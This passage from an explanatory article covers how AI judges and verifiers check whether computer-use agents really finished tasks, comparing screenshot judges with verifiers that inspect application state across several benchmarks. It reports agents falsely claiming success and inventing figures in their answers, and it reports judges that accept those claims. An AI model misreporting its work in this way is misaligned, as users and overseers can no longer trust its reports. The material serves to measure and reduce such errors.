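| The screen shows one item, but not how many exist | A confirmation of order 1042, although order 1043 also exists | The full order list, compared with the list from before the attempt |
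| A message appeared between two pictures | An order page from which the notice "Payment declined" has already vanished | A video, or another source such as the traffic log |

### Pictures from the wrong moment

Some harnesses save each screenshot after the action, but others save it before, so their recordings can lack a screenshot of the final result. OSReward, a set of recordings with human verdicts that Sun and colleagues use, contains screenshots taken before each action. If the agent's last action in such a recording is a click on "Place order", the last screenshot shows the form, and a judge that mistakes it for the result may reject an order that went through. *OS-Themis* (2026), a system of AI judges, tells its verifier when no later screenshot exists and lets it answer "uncertain".

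A screenshot taken after a click can still be too early, because the page may not have finished loading. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026), a system that records successful procedures and replays them, takes one screenshot before each action and another after it, once the screen has had a brief time to settle. A longer wait also helps with pages that display success before the server has answered, but no fixed wait is long enough for every online shop.

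A harness also cannot simply wait until the screen stops changing. In *Screenshots Are Not State*, Abrich (2026) tested visual checks over a compressed remote-desktop connection, and the checks wrongly stopped 40 of 105 runs. A text cursor that had not settled or an image that was still sharpening caused 13 of those stops.

Messages that disappear are harder to capture, because a later screenshot won't show them. A harness that takes a screenshot every ten seconds can easily miss a three-second notice that the bank declined the card. Taking screenshots more often makes this less likely, and if the notice came from the server's response, the traffic log may still contain it.

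Temporary on-screen elements can also make a successful attempt look like a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a task to play a video full screen in the VLC media player. The agent succeeded, but VLC's playback controls were briefly visible over the video. The judge, running on GPT-5.5, took the controls as a sign that the video was not full screen and rejected the attempt. A screenshot taken a few seconds later would probably have settled the question.

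### Evidence outside the picture

A screenshot can look convincing even when the rest of the page contradicts it. In another *VeriCUA* case, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the page's accessibility tree included prices above the user's limit. It also showed that the page was a keyword search, when the task called for the shop's category page. Scrolling would presumably have revealed the expensive shoes, but the type of page is harder to recognize from a picture because search results and a product category can look almost identical.

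The decisive screenshot may also come long before the end of the recording. One agent had to choose a park on a phone and gave an answer that read well. Two of three judges passed the attempt, although a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it chose. A later screenshot or a sharper version of the last one would not have exposed the error.

The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. It then looks at earlier screenshots, and probes the system itself only if the screenshots are insufficient. This order saves time, but if the last screen looks convincing, as it did with the park, the verifier may stop before it reaches the map.

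In *SCOUT* (2026), the verifier plans its search before it sees the agent's attempt. An AI model uses the instruction and a picture of the machine's initial state to list what the agent should have produced, where each item would appear, and which test would verify it. For files on disk, the model also gives the path. This should make the verifier less likely to rely only on the last screen.

### Small text

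Judges often receive smaller images than the agent did. In their comparison, Sun and colleagues shrank the judges' images to 1,280 pixels on the longer side. At that size, letters 12 pixels high on a screen 1,920 pixels wide shrink to 8 pixels, and a zero after a 2 is easy to miss. Their own verifier can enlarge part of a frame or run text recognition on it.

*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a system for operating desktop programs, requires its judge to find exact values in readable form when a task specifies a color code, font size or file path. If the task calls for 11-point text, text that looks about the right size is not enough. The rule prevents guesses, but it also rejects correct work whenever the value isn't displayed. The agent may therefore have to open a properties panel to show the value.

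### Saved work and extra copies

Many editors mark unsaved work, for example with an asterisk beside the file name. The mark is good evidence of unsaved changes, but its absence is weaker evidence that everything has been saved, because many web forms and some programs never show one.

*Interactive Reward Agent* describes a case in which an agent had to mirror a figure in the image editor GIMP and left the save dialog open. The visible dialog was the best sign that the agent had not finished saving, but the judge treated it as an obstacle and tried to close it to see the picture. The judge then found "Undo Flip Layer" in the program's history, concluded that the flip had happened, and passed the attempt.

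The judge's stated reason for its verdict was that the user had not asked for a saved file. The reference label is based on the assumption that someone who asks for an edited image wants to keep it. No screenshot can resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to interpret the instruction.

A screenshot can support a claim about saving if someone closes and reopens the document before taking it. Abrich ranks such checks by strength. The weakest is looking at the same screen after saving. Reopening the record or reading it in a separate session is stronger, and querying the database or file system is strongest. The receipt lists the weakest check used in the attempt, and a result based on pixels alone can't be labeled "VERIFIED". For the batteries, the equivalent of reopening the record is a screenshot of the order history in a new session.

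Judging from a screenshot can lead to rejecting a task that the agent completed correctly. In one *VeriCUA* case, the agent had correctly built a playback queue on a phone. A judge looking at the final screenshot rejected the attempt, and so did a checking script that an AI model had written. Sun and colleagues' verifier found the items in the requested order in the app's database. The script also had access to the device, so access alone was not enough to reach the correct verdict.

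The same two methods made the opposite error when a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both passed the attempt, but checking the phone's media store revealed the extra clips. Sun and colleagues instruct their verifier that "take one video" means exactly one new video since the attempt began. A screenshot of the full video gallery could also have revealed the extra clips, but only if compared with one taken before the attempt.

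A correction by Abrich shows how much a list on the screen helps. An earlier version of the paper reported that agents restarted after a crash created duplicate records in 21 of 32 episodes. Those agents saw only buttons, links and form fields, not the page text, so they often could not tell that a record already existed. In a new test of 32 episodes, the agents could read the page text and keep notes, and they created no duplicates. Six conditions changed between the tests, so the page text may not explain the whole difference. Each record also had a unique code and appeared in a list, like orders in a shop's order history.

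The hardest claim to check with screenshots is that nothing else changed. Someone would have to capture every relevant page before and after the attempt, including the newsletter settings, saved addresses and payment methods.

### Two outcomes behind the same screen

If a successful and a failed attempt produce exactly the same screen, no judge can tell them apart from that screen. Abrich states this formally. Let S be everything visible on the screen. If the deciding fact lies elsewhere, then:

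> P(accept and failed | S) = P(accept | S) × P(failed | S)

Suppose 100 attempts end on the same generic thank-you page, and 10 of them have no order in the database. If a judge accepts all 100, it accepts 10 failures and 90 successes. If a stricter judge rejects half of them at random, it accepts, on average, 5 failures and 45 successes. One in ten accepted attempts is still a failure, because random rejection removes failures and successes in the same proportion.

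The equation follows almost directly from its assumption that the screenshot holds no more information about the outcome. The screenshot can still be useful. If half of all attempts fail but only a tenth of those that reach this page do, seeing the page is good evidence that the attempt succeeded. A better judge just couldn't tell from the screenshot which attempts are in that tenth.

Many failures leave visible traces, and a second screenshot can help find them. Abrich first gave a small model single screenshots from 120 desktop attempts. The model scored 0.52 at ranking successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test on 160 attempts in four unfamiliar programs, a model that compared the first and last screens raised the score from 0.63 to 0.79. That model had also received new training, so the second screenshot may account for only part of the improvement.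 Abrich attributes roughly 45% of the unreported failures in this test to files, mail folders or settings that the screenshots didn't show.

### How designers turn these doubts into rules

Han and colleagues' agent must pass two checks before it can stop. The agent first compares the screen with a list of success criteria. A separate judge then reviews the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps. The judge must find direct evidence for every requirement, and its prompt includes the sentence "Prefer false negatives over false positives." If the judge accepts an attempt but also lists missing steps or writes something like "unclear", a program changes the verdict to a rejection.

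Zhao and colleagues use one prompt to check each step and another to check the goal. Many of these rules correspond to a particular doubt:

| Doubt | Rule | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The effect has not appeared yet | Require a stable screen without open menus or loading signs | Han and colleagues |
| The effect has not appeared yet | Classify a step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked | Zhao and colleagues |
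| The result is out of view | Do not infer it from an icon in the Dock, the menu bar or a program running in the background | Zhao and colleagues |
| The text may be wrong | Look for extra characters and old text, even if the requested words are visible | Zhao and colleagues |
| The work may be unsaved | Reject a visible mark of unsaved changes | Zhao and colleagues |
| The work may be unsaved | Require visible confirmation of saving or sending | Han and colleagues |

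The last rule doesn't help when the confirmation itself is wrong. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a screen can look plausible even when a file's contents are wrong or a write is unfinished.

Zhao and colleagues make one exception to their reliance on the screen. If a record of downloads shows that the requested file exists and is complete, the verifier can accept the task without seeing the file. They also require a separate evaluator to pass the finished result before they store a procedure for reuse, rather than relying on these prompts alone. Their experiments measure how well stored procedures replay, not how often the prompts give the wrong answer.

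*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) takes a different approach for small models that run on a user's own hardware. When the agent proposes to stop, *CANDID* asks the same model for four more suggestions from the same screen and history. It lets the agent stop only if all valid suggestions agree that it should. Otherwise, it discards the proposals to stop and performs one of the other suggested actions. The paper compares this method with a version of the strict prompt from *VLAA-GUI*, which favors false negatives.

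In one attempt, an agent reported that it had shared a document by e-mail while the message was still open with its "Send" button visible. Three of the model's four extra suggestions were to continue, so the agent clicked "Send" instead of stopping. The extra suggestions helped because the screen showed that the message had not been sent. If the screen had looked the same before and after sending, five answers from the same model would not have helped determine whether the message had been sent.

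### What caution costs

A judge may accept most failed tasks even when told to be strict. Lee and Choi gave the *VLAA-GUI*-style prompt to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and it accepted 95 of 112 failed tasks. The agent's success rate fell slightly, from 35.3% to 34.2%. After 73% of rejections, the agent repeated its claim that it was done, which gives an unreliable judge several chances to accept the same failure. Requiring unanimity helped somewhat, but 101 of 137 failed tasks were still accepted. Both counts use the task's final outcome because the benchmark has no verdicts on individual decisions.

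Unanimity helped more with OpenCUA-7B, a model that often stopped too early. Out of 361 tasks, its average false successes fell from 241 to 172. The success rate rose from 26.1% to 30.6%, which is only about 16 more completed tasks, while attempts that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. Most of the prevented false claims therefore became unfinished tasks, which is still better for the user than a false report of success.

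Han and colleagues got better results from their checks with stronger models. With up to 100 steps per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 91 false completion claims with the checks and 105 without them, and its success rate was 71.7% with them and 68.8% without. But checking uses up steps, and when Gemini 3 Flash had only 15 per task, the checks cut its false claims from 63 to 28 but also lowered its success rate by 11.3 percentage points. On a smaller set of tasks, adding the checks to a basic agent raised the number of model calls per task from about 28 to at least 89.

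Checking too often also leads to more wrong rejections. Abrich calculates that if a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in 25 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. It is better to check mainly at the few steps that change something, which for the batteries means the click on "Place order" rather than every page the agent visits before it.

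Sending doubtful cases to a person reduces false reports but adds review work. In 52 runs on healthcare administration tasks, Abrich's strictest setting reduced false successes from 32 to 1. It sent 45 runs to a person, including 17 that the agent had completed correctly.

A wrong rejection does the most harm when it leads an agent to repeat an action that had worked, such as placing an order. Preferring false negatives is therefore safer when grading finished attempts than when the agent will try again after a rejection. To avoid repeating actions after a crash, Abrich's system logs each change before making it, then looks for the saved record before deciding whether to try again.

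## How accurately do AI models judge success from screenshots?

The best AI judges, given only the recording of an attempt, agree with people on about 90% of ordinary attempts and about 70% of hard ones. How good 90% agreement is depends on how often a judge would agree with people by chance.

### Cohen's kappa

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests how well agents recover from errors made earlier in a long task. People and a judge running on GPT-5.6 assessed the same 245 attempts:

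| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People passed** | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| **People failed** | 7 | 209 | 216 |
| **Total** | 29 | 216 | 245 |

The judge's verdicts matched the people's on 231 attempts (94%), but marking every attempt as a failure would have matched the people's verdicts on 216 (88%).

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of passes at random.

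1. Observed agreement: p_o = 231/245 = 0.943.
2. Chance agreement: both pass an attempt with probability (29/245)² and both fail it with probability (216/245)², so p_e = 0.014 + 0.777 = 0.791.
3. κ = (0.943 − 0.791) / (1 − 0.791) = 0.73.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is what the judge that fails everything would get.

Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, so it can't replace the separate error rates. This judge's false positive rate is 3% (7/216), and its false negative rate is 24% (7/29). Because successes were rare, 24% of the attempts it passed were failures.

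### WebVoyager's judge

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, built one of the first widely used judges for a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The model GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, but not the agent's actions. On 300 attempts that people had also assessed, more screenshots brought better agreement:

| Screenshots | Agreement with people | κ |
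|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Before discussing their verdicts, three human annotators also agreed with each other at 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge therefore looked about as reliable as a person, at least on attempts of up to 15 steps.

*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows the same method, using the last 15 screenshots and replacing the retired GPT-4V with GPT-4o. It reports that scores barely changed when GPT-4o judged the attempts three times. The scores are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong if GPT-4o makes the same mistakes each time.

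### WebJudge

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues doubted these results in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. People checked every attempt by six agents. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%, and the other four on about 30%.

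Some of the gap came from WebVoyager's easy tasks. A simple program that searched Google and opened one result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. The judge was also too lenient because it read the agent's final answers, which often contained invented details.

Xue and colleagues therefore left the final answer out of their own judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
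2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

With the same model, o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts and WebVoyager's method agreed on 78.7%. A third method, which looked only at the final screenshot, agreed on 79.5%. WebJudge's advantage grew with the length of the attempt. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots per attempt, too many for a model to read carefully at once, and the final screenshot alone doesn't show most of the work.

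WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, so it can't fully judge tasks where the user wanted an answer. If the user asked for the price of batteries, WebJudge can judge whether the agent found the price, but not whether the agent reported it correctly.

A judge can also estimate an agent's success rate well while getting many individual attempts wrong. For the agent Agent-E, people judged 28% of attempts successful and WebJudge judged 27% successful, yet they agreed on only 86.3% of attempts. If all 300 attempts were scored, WebJudge accepted 19 failures and rejected 22 successes. These errors nearly cancel out in the success rate, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular battery order went through. Of the 81 attempts WebJudge accepted, 19 were failures, almost a quarter.

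### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* tested judges more broadly, on 1,302 attempts by four models across five benchmarks. Experts labeled each attempt for success, side effects and repetitive behavior. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded. None of the 12 judges exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures.

The benchmarks' official checkers made the opposite error, rejecting 44% of the successful attempts, compared with 17% for the most precise judge. Their precision was 83.8%. WebJudge later reached 82.0% precision on the same data, according to Xue and colleagues, but it also rejected many successful attempts.

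One of the failures the judge accepted resembles the battery order. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Judges were much worse at detecting side effects. When a GPT-4o mini judge flagged one, it was correct only about 7% of the time, partly because side effects were rare in this data.

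### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge from Microsoft, called the Universal Verifier. It divides one verdict into many smaller ones:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, from the user's instruction alone.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
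3. For each criterion, a program keeps the few most relevant screenshots.
4. A model extracts the evidence from each of them.
5. The verifier adjusts the rubric to what the agent found. For example, a criterion that applies only if the batteries are out of stock drops out if they are available.
6. The verifier scores the criteria once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots. Where the two disagree, the screenshots take precedence.
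7. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user did not ask for.
8. The verifier decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
9. It lists the errors and the steps at which they occurred.

For the battery order, the relevance ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Screenshot | Right batteries | Two packs | Office address | Order submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
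| Product page | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkout form | 5 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Thank-you page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The thank-you page is the best evidence that the agent submitted the order, but the number of packs is shown on the cart page. A judge that sees only the last screenshot would have to guess the quantity, and one that sees dozens of screenshots at once may overlook it.

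Writing the rubric first prevents the model from choosing criteria that match what the agent did. The model tended to do this in early versions, where a single call both wrote and scored the rubric. If the agent had ordered one pack, for example, the rubric might require only "AA batteries" and omit the quantity.

Rubrics can also include too many requirements. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also included points for ticket information and links, which the user had not requested, and the agent scored 5 of 9. The improved rubric dropped those items, so the same attempt scored 5 of 6 and changed from a failure to a success. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa during development.

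The two-pass scoring is meant to catch invented details. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The agent's answer looks plausible on its own, and a tired human reviewer could easily miss the mismatch.

The verifier gives a process score for how well the agent worked and a yes-or-no outcome for whether the user got what they wanted. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply. If the shop has run out of batteries and the agent clearly reports this, the process score can be perfect even though the outcome is a failure. If the agent orders the batteries and adds a warranty, the outcome is a failure but the process score drops only partly.

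All this takes many model calls. Judging an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, though most can run in parallel. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) instead sends the judge up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request of about 500 MB. It reports success only with GPT-5.6 models.

### The Universal Verifier's error rates

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Microsoft experts labeled 140 attempts, and annotators for the company Browserbase labeled 106. The table gives false positive rates (FPR), false negative rates (FNR) and kappa for the outcome.

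| Judge | Model | FPR, 140 set | FNR, 140 set | κ, 140 set | FPR, 106 set | FNR, 106 set | κ, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
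| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepts very few failures, but it rejects nearly a third of the successes.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design, because the older judges remained well behind even with the same model. The kappa scores fit this explanation, but the false positive rates fit it much less well. On the 140 attempts, giving WebVoyager's judge the newer model cut its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10. The Universal Verifier running on the older GPT-4o still had a false positive rate of 0.36, with a kappa of 0.53. The design therefore improved overall agreement more than the newer model did, but the newer model accounted for most of the drop in false positives.

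The false positive rate of 0.01 also rests on few cases. The error rates published for single runs are consistent with a set containing 59 failures, and a judge with a false positive rate of about 5% could make no mistakes on that many. The main developer also tuned the verifier on the same 140 attempts, over 32 experiments in three weeks. The 106 attempts are a better test in this respect, though their labels have a different problem.

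Error rates can also change with the agent. When Rosset and colleagues used the verifier to regrade GPT-5's attempts on WebVoyager's tasks, it accepted 71%, while the benchmark's own judge accepted 91%. The verifier had rejected 32% of Fara-7B's successes. At that rate, it could have accepted at most about 68% of GPT-5's attempts, even if all of them had succeeded. Its false negative rate must therefore be lower for GPT-5, perhaps because a stronger agent leaves clearer evidence.

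### How far people agree about success

The Browserbase annotators assessed each attempt twice, first without the Universal Verifier's verdict and then after reading it. The error rates in the table above use the second set of labels. For one run of the verifier, the published rates fit these counts:

| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **People said success, before reading the verdict** | 11 | 18 |
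| **People said failure, before** | 4 | 73 |
| **People said success, after reading the verdict** | 11 | 6 |
| **People said failure, after** | 4 | 85 |

Before reading the verifier's verdicts, people counted 29 successes. The verifier had rejected 18 of them, a false negative rate of 62%. After reading the verdicts, people counted only 17 successes, and the rate fell to 35%, although the verdicts had not changed.

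Some of the changed labels were real corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose the wrong car, and an annotator noticed a cheaper listing only after reading the verifier's explanation. Other annotators may have deferred to a detailed, confidently worded explanation. Showing a second group the same evidence without a verdict would help separate real corrections from deference.

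Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This is true with the later labels, where kappa is 0.58 for the verifier and 0.53 between two annotators, but not with the earlier, independent labels, where the values are 0.39 and 0.57. With either set of labels, 4 of the 15 attempts the verifier accepted were failures, although its false positive rate was only about 5%.

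People in other datasets also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 1,128 attempts, and all three agreed on 75% of them.

| Dataset | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| WebVoyager | κ of 0.70 among three people |
| AgentRewardBench | 89.3% between two people, on one agent's WebArena attempts |
| Browserbase's 106 attempts | 79.6% between two people, before they read the verdict |
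| OSReward | 83.3% on average between any two of three people |

These rates limit what a comparison with human labels can establish. If two people each mislabel 11.5% of attempts, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 79.6% of attempts (0.885² + 0.115²), which matches the rate for the Browserbase annotators. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with either person on only 88.5% of attempts. Two judges that agree with one person's labels 86% and 88% of the time may therefore be equally accurate.

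Majority votes and discussions remove many random mistakes, but not those that several people share. Of the 34 individual verdicts that the Browserbase annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure, which suggests that people tend to miss the same kind of error. Sun, Cheng and colleagues sent every split verdict to two senior reviewers, who discussed it and then decided, but 18 of 373 attempts checked later still had the wrong label.

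More careful reading can't settle disagreements about what the user wanted. If someone asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place, people disagree about whether the answer can leave out its second venue in Mexico City. Written guidelines can settle such cases, but teams settle them differently. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had labeled successes, and judged eight of them to be failures.

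The difference can matter for purchases. In a published rubric for a task that ends with buying a face wash on Amazon, the Universal Verifier requires the agent to stop at the "critical point", the last step before a transaction that needs the user's permission. An agent that stops there without permission counts as successful in both process and outcome. An agent that fills in the checkout form for the batteries and then stops could therefore pass without placing the order. Before using a judge's verdict to check the words "order placed", a developer should find out whether "success" includes placing the order.

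AI models also disagree with each other when used as annotators. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models with the same written instructions reviewed 150 attempts and differed on the verdict or the error category in 74 of them.

### Recent models on ordinary and hard attempts

*OSReward* makes the broadest comparison, testing 27 judges on 1,019 attempts across websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Human annotators labeled 440 attempts as successes and 579 as failures. For each attempt, the judges received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. A subset contains 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the annotators had disagreed, and 70% of these cases are failures.

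| Judge | Accuracy, all | FPR, all | FNR, all | Accuracy, hard | FPR, hard | FNR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 20% | 3% | 59.2% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 3% | 39.4% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 99% | 1% |

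On the hard cases, a judge that always answers "fail" would match Claude Opus 4.8's 69.7% accuracy while rejecting every success, so the two error rates are more informative here than accuracy. People also found these attempts hard. When three annotators split two to one, at most two are right, so a single annotator is right at most 67% of the time on average in such cases.

GPT-5.2 is unusually strict. Its error rates on the full set, 8% and 27%, are close to those of the Universal Verifier on Browserbase's attempts, where the verifier also ran on GPT-5.2. The tasks differ, but the similarity is another reason to think that the choice of model explains much of the verifier's strictness.

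Most judges accept failed attempts more often than they reject successful ones. Across all judges, Sun, Cheng and colleagues counted three accepted failures for every rejected success, and in two-thirds of all errors the judge accepted an incomplete task. Judges that read the agent's reasoning tend to accept a failed attempt when the agent describes it as a success. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were clearly not zero.

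In *OSReward*, varying the number of final screenshots a judge received from one to sixteen changed its accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. WebVoyager's judge had gained ten points from seeing the whole attempt, probably because it did not receive the agent's actions, so its only information about earlier steps came from the screenshots. *OSReward* did not test the Universal Verifier's method of choosing the relevant screenshots.

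A good judge is expensive to run on many attempts. Judging the full set once cost about $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed. It judged the same set for $1.36 with 86.1% accuracy. Training cut its false positive rate from 40% to 14% but raised its false negative rate from 1% to 13%. On the hard cases, it still accepted 42% of the failures.

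Running a judge again does not reliably catch its errors. Repeating the same judgment with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts but left overall accuracy almost the same. A majority vote of the three best judges scored only about one point higher than the single best judge, because the three tended to misjudge the same attempts. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict for 99% of attempts, but voting does not show which judge was correct.

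## Does it help if the verifier can inspect the application itself?

Inspecting the application helps, mainly when screenshots don't show an attempt's outcome. The most detailed evidence comes from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues), a verifier that inspects the application. It accepted at most half as many failed attempts as a judge that saw only the final screenshot. But a verifier with this access can still misread what it finds, and it can change the state it is supposed to check.

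### From the instruction to a verdict

On a live machine, *VeriCUA* starts work when the agent stops:

1. It looks around. It lists the relevant applications and folders and the structure of their databases, because an instruction to save a note doesn't say where the application keeps its notes.
2. It writes the requirements. A model drafts two lists and merges them, marking each requirement as hard (the task fails without it) or soft. Every hard requirement must follow from the instruction. A folder found in step 1 is only a place to look, not an extra condition.
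3. It chooses checks. Where possible, a model writes two small checkers for each hard requirement, which look in different places. Each checker combines commands that read the screen or stored data with a condition on what they return. A program evaluates simple conditions, and a model judges those that depend on meaning or on a picture.
4. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The attempt succeeded if every hard requirement is met and failed if any is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

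For the battery order, the result might look like this (the readings are invented):

| Requirement | What the verifier reads | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt created exactly one new order | The orders table contains order 1042, which was not there before, and no other new order | Met |
| The order is for two single packs of AA batteries | Its only line has the product AA-SINGLE and a quantity of 2 | Met |
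| The order goes to the office address | The order refers to saved address number 3, but the verifier can't read the address table | Unknown |

The verifier would abstain here, unless it found the address elsewhere in the shop's data.

### Why one reading confirms and two are needed to reject

Under the rule described earlier, the agent's message "order placed" is only asserted evidence, which is never enough by itself to mark a requirement as met. The verifying model can't change this, because the harness labels each reading as asserted or attested according to the command that produced it. The harness also rejects any finding that cites a command it never ran, so the verifier can't invent evidence.

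If the user asked a question, the agent's answer is the result the verifier must check. The harness supplies the submitted answer as attested evidence, which establishes what the agent answered but not that the answer is right. Likewise, if the agent wrote "order 1042 confirmed" in a text file, reading the file would establish only that it contains those words.

On a live machine, one attested reading of persisted data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but two separate checks must refute it before it is marked as unmet. This is reasonable because a record that exists is stronger evidence than a search that finds nothing. A new row for two packs of batteries has few explanations other than an order. If a query returns no row, the order may be missing, but the verifier may also have searched too early or searched the wrong table, as *OpenComputer*'s verifier did with the photo tags. A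 second check in a different place makes it less likely that the verifier missed the row by searching the wrong table, but it doesn't help if both checks ran too early.

The harness for the phone tests records the applications' storage before the attempt so that an old entry, such as last week's order, doesn't count as a confirmation.

### Results on live machines

Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on OSWorld, AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific desktop software). They compared it with two alternatives that also ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The first was a judge given the instruction and the final screenshot. In the second, a model wrote a checking script for each task, and the script ran once with full access to the machine. The benchmarks' official checkers supplied the reference labels.

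| Environment | Verifier | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 6 of 41 (15%) | 10 of 33 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Written checkers | 82.4% | 8 of 41 (20%) | 5 of 33 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Inspecting verifier | 90.5% | 3 of 41 (7%) | 4 of 33 | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 56 of 201 (28%) | 40 of 160 | 100% |
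| OSWorld | Written checkers | 75.9% | 52 of 201 (26%) | 35 of 160 | 100% |
| OSWorld | Inspecting verifier | 79.5% | 28 of 201 (14%) | 46 of 160 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 32 of 129 (25%) | 16 of 40 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Written checkers | 76.9% | 28 of 129 (22%) | 11 of 40 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Inspecting verifier | 86.4% | 7 of 129 (5%) | 16 of 40 | 70% |

The percentages in the "Failures accepted" column are false positive rates. The counts follow from the published precision and recall. For AndroidWorld, the counts give false positive rates that differ slightly from the printed 15.4%, 16.9% and 7.7%.

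The inspecting verifier has the highest accuracy and the lowest false positive rate in all three environments. About 18 of its 28 false positives on OSWorld seem to be errors by the official checker. But it also rejected more successful attempts on OSWorld than either alternative.

The checking scripts had full access to the machine but accepted almost as many failures as the screenshot judge, and on AndroidWorld they accepted more. They could query the wrong places because the model that wrote them had not inspected the machine first. Sun and colleagues single out the scientific programs, where the scripts were often a poor match for the software. The scripts also lacked the record of the state before the attempt, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better procedure and how much from better information.

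The screenshot judge was a weak baseline because it received only one screenshot and gave a one-word answer. The comparison therefore probably overstates the advantage of inspecting the application over judges that read the whole recording. On ScienceBoard, rejecting every attempt would have been 76.3% accurate, which is higher than the screenshot judge's accuracy.

The inspecting verifier rejected about 80% of false completion reports across the three environments, and it rejected more than either alternative in each environment. On ScienceBoard, the written checkers rejected 101 of the 129 failed attempts but rarely rejected a false completion report, so most of the failures they caught must have been attempts that the agent had not reported as complete. An overall false positive rate can therefore obscure how often a verifier accepts false completion reports, which are the failures that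 matter most to someone who has just read "order placed".

### What abstention buys

*VeriCUA* abstained on between 18% and 30% of attempts. The published rates imply roughly this breakdown:

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correctly | 29 | 114 | 24 |
| Accepted, wrongly | 3 | 28 | 7 |
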